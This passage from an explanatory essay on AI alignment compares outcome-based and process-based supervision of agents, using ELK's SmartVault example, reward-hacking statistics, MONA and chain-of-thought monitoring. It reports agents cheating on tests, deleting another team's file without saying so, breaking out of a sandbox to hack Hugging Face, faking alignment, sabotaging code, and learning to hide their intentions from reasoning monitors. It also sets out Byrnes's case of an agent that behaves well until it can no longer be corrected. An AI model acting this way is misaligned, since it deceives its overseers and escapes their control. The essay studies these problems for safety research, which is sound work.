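Suppose the system can choose from 100,000 plans. In 99,000 of them, the thief visibly takes the diamond. Another 900 keep it safe, and in the last 100 the diamond disappears but the camera still shows it. The camera is right about 99.9% of the plans. But the system selects from the 1,000 plans in which the camera shows the diamond, and 10% of those are thefts. If better thieves defeat all but 50 of the safe plans, the camera is still right about 99.9% of all plans, but two-thirds of the plans the system selects from are thefts.

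Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install several independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on this, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool every sensor. They also think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

#### Would waiting reveal the theft?

An owner who waits will often find out about the theft, for example when a buyer's jeweller tests the stone or the real one turns up at an auction. Nobody has to understand how the thief did it. Cotra made a similar distinction in a comment on ARC's announcement of the report, saying that the method of theft could be beyond human comprehension, but people should still be able to understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

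Suppose that 90 of the 100 hidden thefts are discovered within a year. A system trained on the one-year label would choose from 900 safe plans and ten thefts, so the share of thefts would fall from 10% to 1.1%. With the better thieves, it would fall from 67% to 17%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining thefts are the best hidden, and they still count as successes. Once developers train on the jeweller's inspection, it becomes another sensor, and a good enough fake will pass it.

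Waiting for an outcome works best when something later depends on the diamond itself, as traffic depends on the strength of a bridge. If the owner only ever looks at the diamond, a perfect fake will go undetected no matter how long anyone waits. Even a correct label comes too late to save this diamond, though it can help protect later ones.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning systems, made a broader objection in a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton. He doesn't think their proposal would make agents do what users want, though he agrees that agents could become extremely capable by learning from experience.

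An agent that maximises some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps has no incentive to protect anything else. In Byrnes's extreme example, a powerful enough agent would force its user to exercise forever on pain of death. Silver has suggested that feedback from people would prevent such results. In his example, an agent told to make paperclips would change course if it began to cause distress, because people's feedback would change its reward.

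Byrnes answers that such feedback only selects one reward from a set of possible rewards. Suppose the network can put any weights on 100 measurements. If a powerful agent would do something terrible under every choice of weights, a better way of choosing them doesn't help. Distress is also a measurement, and an agent could lower that measurement by stopping people from complaining.

The best reply is that developers don't need a perfect reward in advance. When an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by going round in circles, its developers could change the reward or the course. People can also notice lying and cheating and penalise them, and a company that wants to sell an agent has good commercial reasons to do so. Byrnes accepts that this routine works today and expects it to keep working for some time. He also thinks current language models are a different case, because they learned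 most of their behaviour by imitating human text.

He worries about an agent that plans well enough to anticipate the correction. It would treat the developers' intervention as one more obstacle, behave well while they could still shut it down, and act differently later. Both sides therefore expect developers to get better at removing the cheating they can see, but they disagree about whether people will still be able to see it when agents are much more capable.

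### How often agents cheat now

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models do this in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

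The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page with others that Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) took from its results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

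These figures support the reply to Byrnes. Two of the most capable models cheat least, so detectable cheating doesn't have to increase with ability. The figures don't settle the disagreement, though, because Byrnes also expects visible cheating to fall at this stage.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how hard testers look for it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of computer-hacking challenges, found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited each run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from files belonging to the test itself.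 If a developer had used those passes as training labels, more than a third of the rewards would have gone to cheating.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the system that ran the tests.

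A model that cheats less only when it expects a competent check is closer to what Byrnes fears. *why do models task game*, an investigation of several models, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended on what it believed about oversight and about the grader's ability. A low rate of cheating in a well-supervised test may therefore not hold where the model expects nobody to look, though the finding doesn't show that the model was waiting for a chance to cheat.

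### Mistakes that further training can correct

Whether people can tolerate an agent's mistakes depends on how much harm they do before the agent can be corrected. In the 2021 post *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the agent's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Errors still do harm, but retraining can remove them before the harm adds up to much.

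A long delay can turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one. Suppose a health assistant gives 1,000 pieces of advice a day and 2% of them injure someone. If injuries appear after one day and retraining takes ten, the assistant gives about 220 pieces of harmful advice before the developers correct it. If injuries take 90 days to appear, it gives about 2,000. Developers might accept that many injuries if they were sore knees, but not if they were permanent disabilities.

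A single failure can also remove the chance to learn from it. Byrnes describes an agent that sends a copy of itself outside its developers' control and another that edits its own reward. Either event would be correctly labelled a failure, but the developers might no longer be able to use that label to train the agent.

In a milder case in July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The designers had intended a test in which mistakes would do little harm, but the agents' actions had effects outside it. A score based only on correct answers would also have rewarded agents for stealing the answers.

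Most of the mistakes that people have reported so far did little harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. An automated classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents fail, since people rarely post about an agent that worked as intended.

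The same failure rate can be acceptable in one setting and far too high in another. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. That is a nuisance if the cheating deletes a file that someone can restore from a backup. If one failure would be a disaster, developers might want evidence that the risk per task is below one in a million, which by the rule of three would require about three million attempts without a failure.

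Developers can limit the harm from an agent's mistakes by giving it backups, spending limits and simulated environments, and by asking a person to approve anything irreversible. The agent then gets its outcome labels from cases where errors do little harm, and its developers have to hope that what it learned there also holds where errors do more.

### From cases with outcomes to cases without them

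One reason for optimism is that a model can learn more from its labels than the labels contain. The experiment that Leike cited, in which a small model supplied the labels for a larger one, comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

(large model trained on the small model's labels − small model) / (large model trained on true labels − small model).

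Suppose a small model scores 60% and a large model scores 90% when trained on true labels. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. With an extra training term that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, although its supervisor was only about as good as GPT-2. GPT-4 had probably learned much of what it needed before this training, and the weak labels helped to bring it out.

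These models are now several generations old, and the experiment varied the quality of the labels. Delayed outcomes raise a different problem, because their labels may be correct but come from short or ordinary cases. A long case can involve something that short ones never contain, as the fialuridine trials showed. Training one model on news questions that resolved within months made its forecasts for 2025 to 2028 more consistent on one check and less consistent on another.

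#### Two ways to answer the easy questions

Christiano and colleagues explain more precisely how a lesson can fail to carry over. They want to ask the SmartVault's predictor whether the diamond is really there, because the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to predict what the camera will show. So they imagine adding a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions, and training it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

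Two reporters would get every training question right: one that translates the predictor's conclusions into terms people understand, and one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when tampering is good enough to fool people, and the training data contain no such cases. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the second reporter scores better.

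Delayed outcomes can improve on this. If the labels come from a jeweller a year later, a reporter that only imitates someone watching the video will be wrong whenever the video was misleading and the jeweller was right. But a reporter that predicts the jeweller's conclusion would fit all the new labels and still be wrong about any fake the jeweller would miss. The labels therefore don't show whether the model has learned to report the truth or to predict what the jeweller will conclude.

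Researchers are still working on this problem. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) have formally defined it using diagrams of causes and incentives. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead looks for signs that a model is predicting a picture of a diamond for a different reason than usual, which might reveal tampering without anyone having to label it.

#### When the wrong lesson carries over

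There is also good experimental evidence that systems can carry cheating from one task to another. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents this as a reason to take even minor cheating seriously.

Hubinger (2025) and other researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage the code for this research project. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

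The researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but not to misbehave more widely. The effect of a reward therefore depended on how the instructions described the behaviour, and two developers with identical outcome labels could end up with very different systems.

Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents can learn to cheat just by seeing another agent's cheat. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some saw a teammate's cheat that had passed an automated check. When they moved to a new problem, where they could see no earlier work, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. Rejection by an AI reviewer did not fully stop the spread, as 34% of agents who saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

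### Supervising the steps instead of the result

Process-based supervision trains a system on whether its steps look sound to an evaluator, whatever the result. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had produced any images, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

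The first argument for this kind of supervision is that it works when outcomes aren't available yet. Nobody can wait 30 years to learn whether a policy was wise, but people can check whether an analysis found the relevant studies, read them correctly and drew a reasonable conclusion. If developers can train AI only on quick results, it will get better at keeping people watching videos well before it gets better at long-range planning.

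Second, a system that isn't rewarded for the final measurement has no reason to tamper with it. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that systems trained on outcomes will eventually corrupt sensors or institutions if that is the easiest way to get a high score.

A model trained only on final answers can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) reports that, on school mathematics problems, training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on the steps, but some of those answers came from faulty reasoning. With feedback on the steps, or from a model that had learned to imitate such feedback, 3.4% of correct answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

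#### MONA

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps reinforcement learning but changes which rewards can influence each step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step *t* to increase the reward at that step and at all later ones:

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA trains each step to increase only that step's reward, *r*ₜ, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

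In one of the paper's settings, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

| First step | Overseer's rating of the tests | Average reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Write trivial tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy. MONA compares only the first-step scores, 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.5 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests. Both methods use the same information, and the overseer doesn't have to realise that trivial tests are part of a trick.

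Another experiment recreates the tampered camera in a small grid. An agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, but the designers want only one box to go in, so a camera ends the game when it detects one falling in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push more than one box into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box, because blocking the camera brought neither an immediate reward nor approval.

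MONA doesn't prevent a trick that fits into a single step. It also depends on the overseer actually judging each step in advance. If the overseer instead approved whatever had led to high scores in the past, the incentive to write trivial tests would return.

#### The evaluator's limits return

Requiring approval for each step brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton object to, since an evaluator may reject a good step that nobody understands yet. In 2016, expert commentators at first thought that one of the Go program AlphaGo's best moves against the champion Lee Sedol was a mistake. Silver and Sutton want systems to find plans that people don't yet understand, while MONA is designed to prevent such plans because people can't tell the good ones from the dangerous ones. Byrnes thinks MONA's restriction is probably too severe for the most capable agents, though he agrees that it makes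 them safer.

Reasoning steps that look sound can also lead to a bad result. A panel of cardiologists would have approved each step of the reasoning behind the drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, and closer inspection by people with the same beliefs would not have revealed that the drugs were killing patients.

### When training penalises the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give evaluators a process to inspect. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading the stronger model's reasoning, often more reliably than by looking only at its actions. Including the weaker model's verdict in the reward also helped at first. But under stronger training pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions, as the AI commentator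 Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Google found the same effect after accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Change during training | |
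|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the reasoning to mention shortcuts less often, although it comes from one small run.

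*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning is also a measurement, and a system can learn to make it look better without behaving any better. This is less of a problem for MONA's overseer, who rates actions such as the tests themselves. But an overseer who can't judge an action without the system's explanation again relies on something the system can learn to manipulate.

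### Combining approval with outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall between the two kinds of supervision. They suggest training an AI business adviser to propose actions that people would choose in advance, then using predictions of long-term results to choose between proposals that look about equally good. Requiring approval keeps out plans that people can see are unacceptable, and the predictions add information that the approvers lack.

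In the SmartVault example, the risk of selecting a theft grows with the number of plans the system compares. Suppose that, of the 1,000 plans that look good on camera, cautious approvers reject 95 of the 100 thefts and half of the 900 safe plans, leaving five thefts and 450 safe plans. In the worst case, a theft always has the best predicted result. If the system then compares ten approved plans chosen at random, it has about an 11% chance of selecting a theft. If it compares 100, the chance is about 71%. Designers can therefore reduce the damage from a bad measurement by having the system compare fewer options on it, but the system will then miss some better plans.

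A stricter design trains the system only on approval and uses later outcomes to check the approvers. Engineers might approve or reject the repairs an AI proposes for a bridge, while the owner records how the approved repairs hold up over ten years. The AI gains nothing by falsifying the inspection records, because they don't affect its reward. The owner can still learn from the outcomes that one engineer approves too many repairs that fail, even if no colleague could have spotted the mistakes at the time.

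This check is slow, because it would take about 290 repairs from each engineer to distinguish one whose approved repairs succeed 80% of the time from one whose approved repairs succeed 70%. The labels also cover only approved repairs, since nobody learns how the rejected ones would have performed. And if the owner keeps replacing engineers until the records look good, the AI will learn from people chosen for those records. The incentive to game the outcome then returns, though more weakly and after a longer delay.

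For that reason, developers also need some evidence that never affects training. The SmartVault's owner could send a jeweller to randomly chosen vaults and keep the results out of the system's reward. If 1% of the vaults were empty, 300 inspections would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The jeweller could still miss a perfect fake, but training would not have favoured fakes that deceive this test. When an inspection finds an empty vault, it is safer to find out how the theft happened and change the design than to add the case to the training data, so that inspections can still test whether the new design works.
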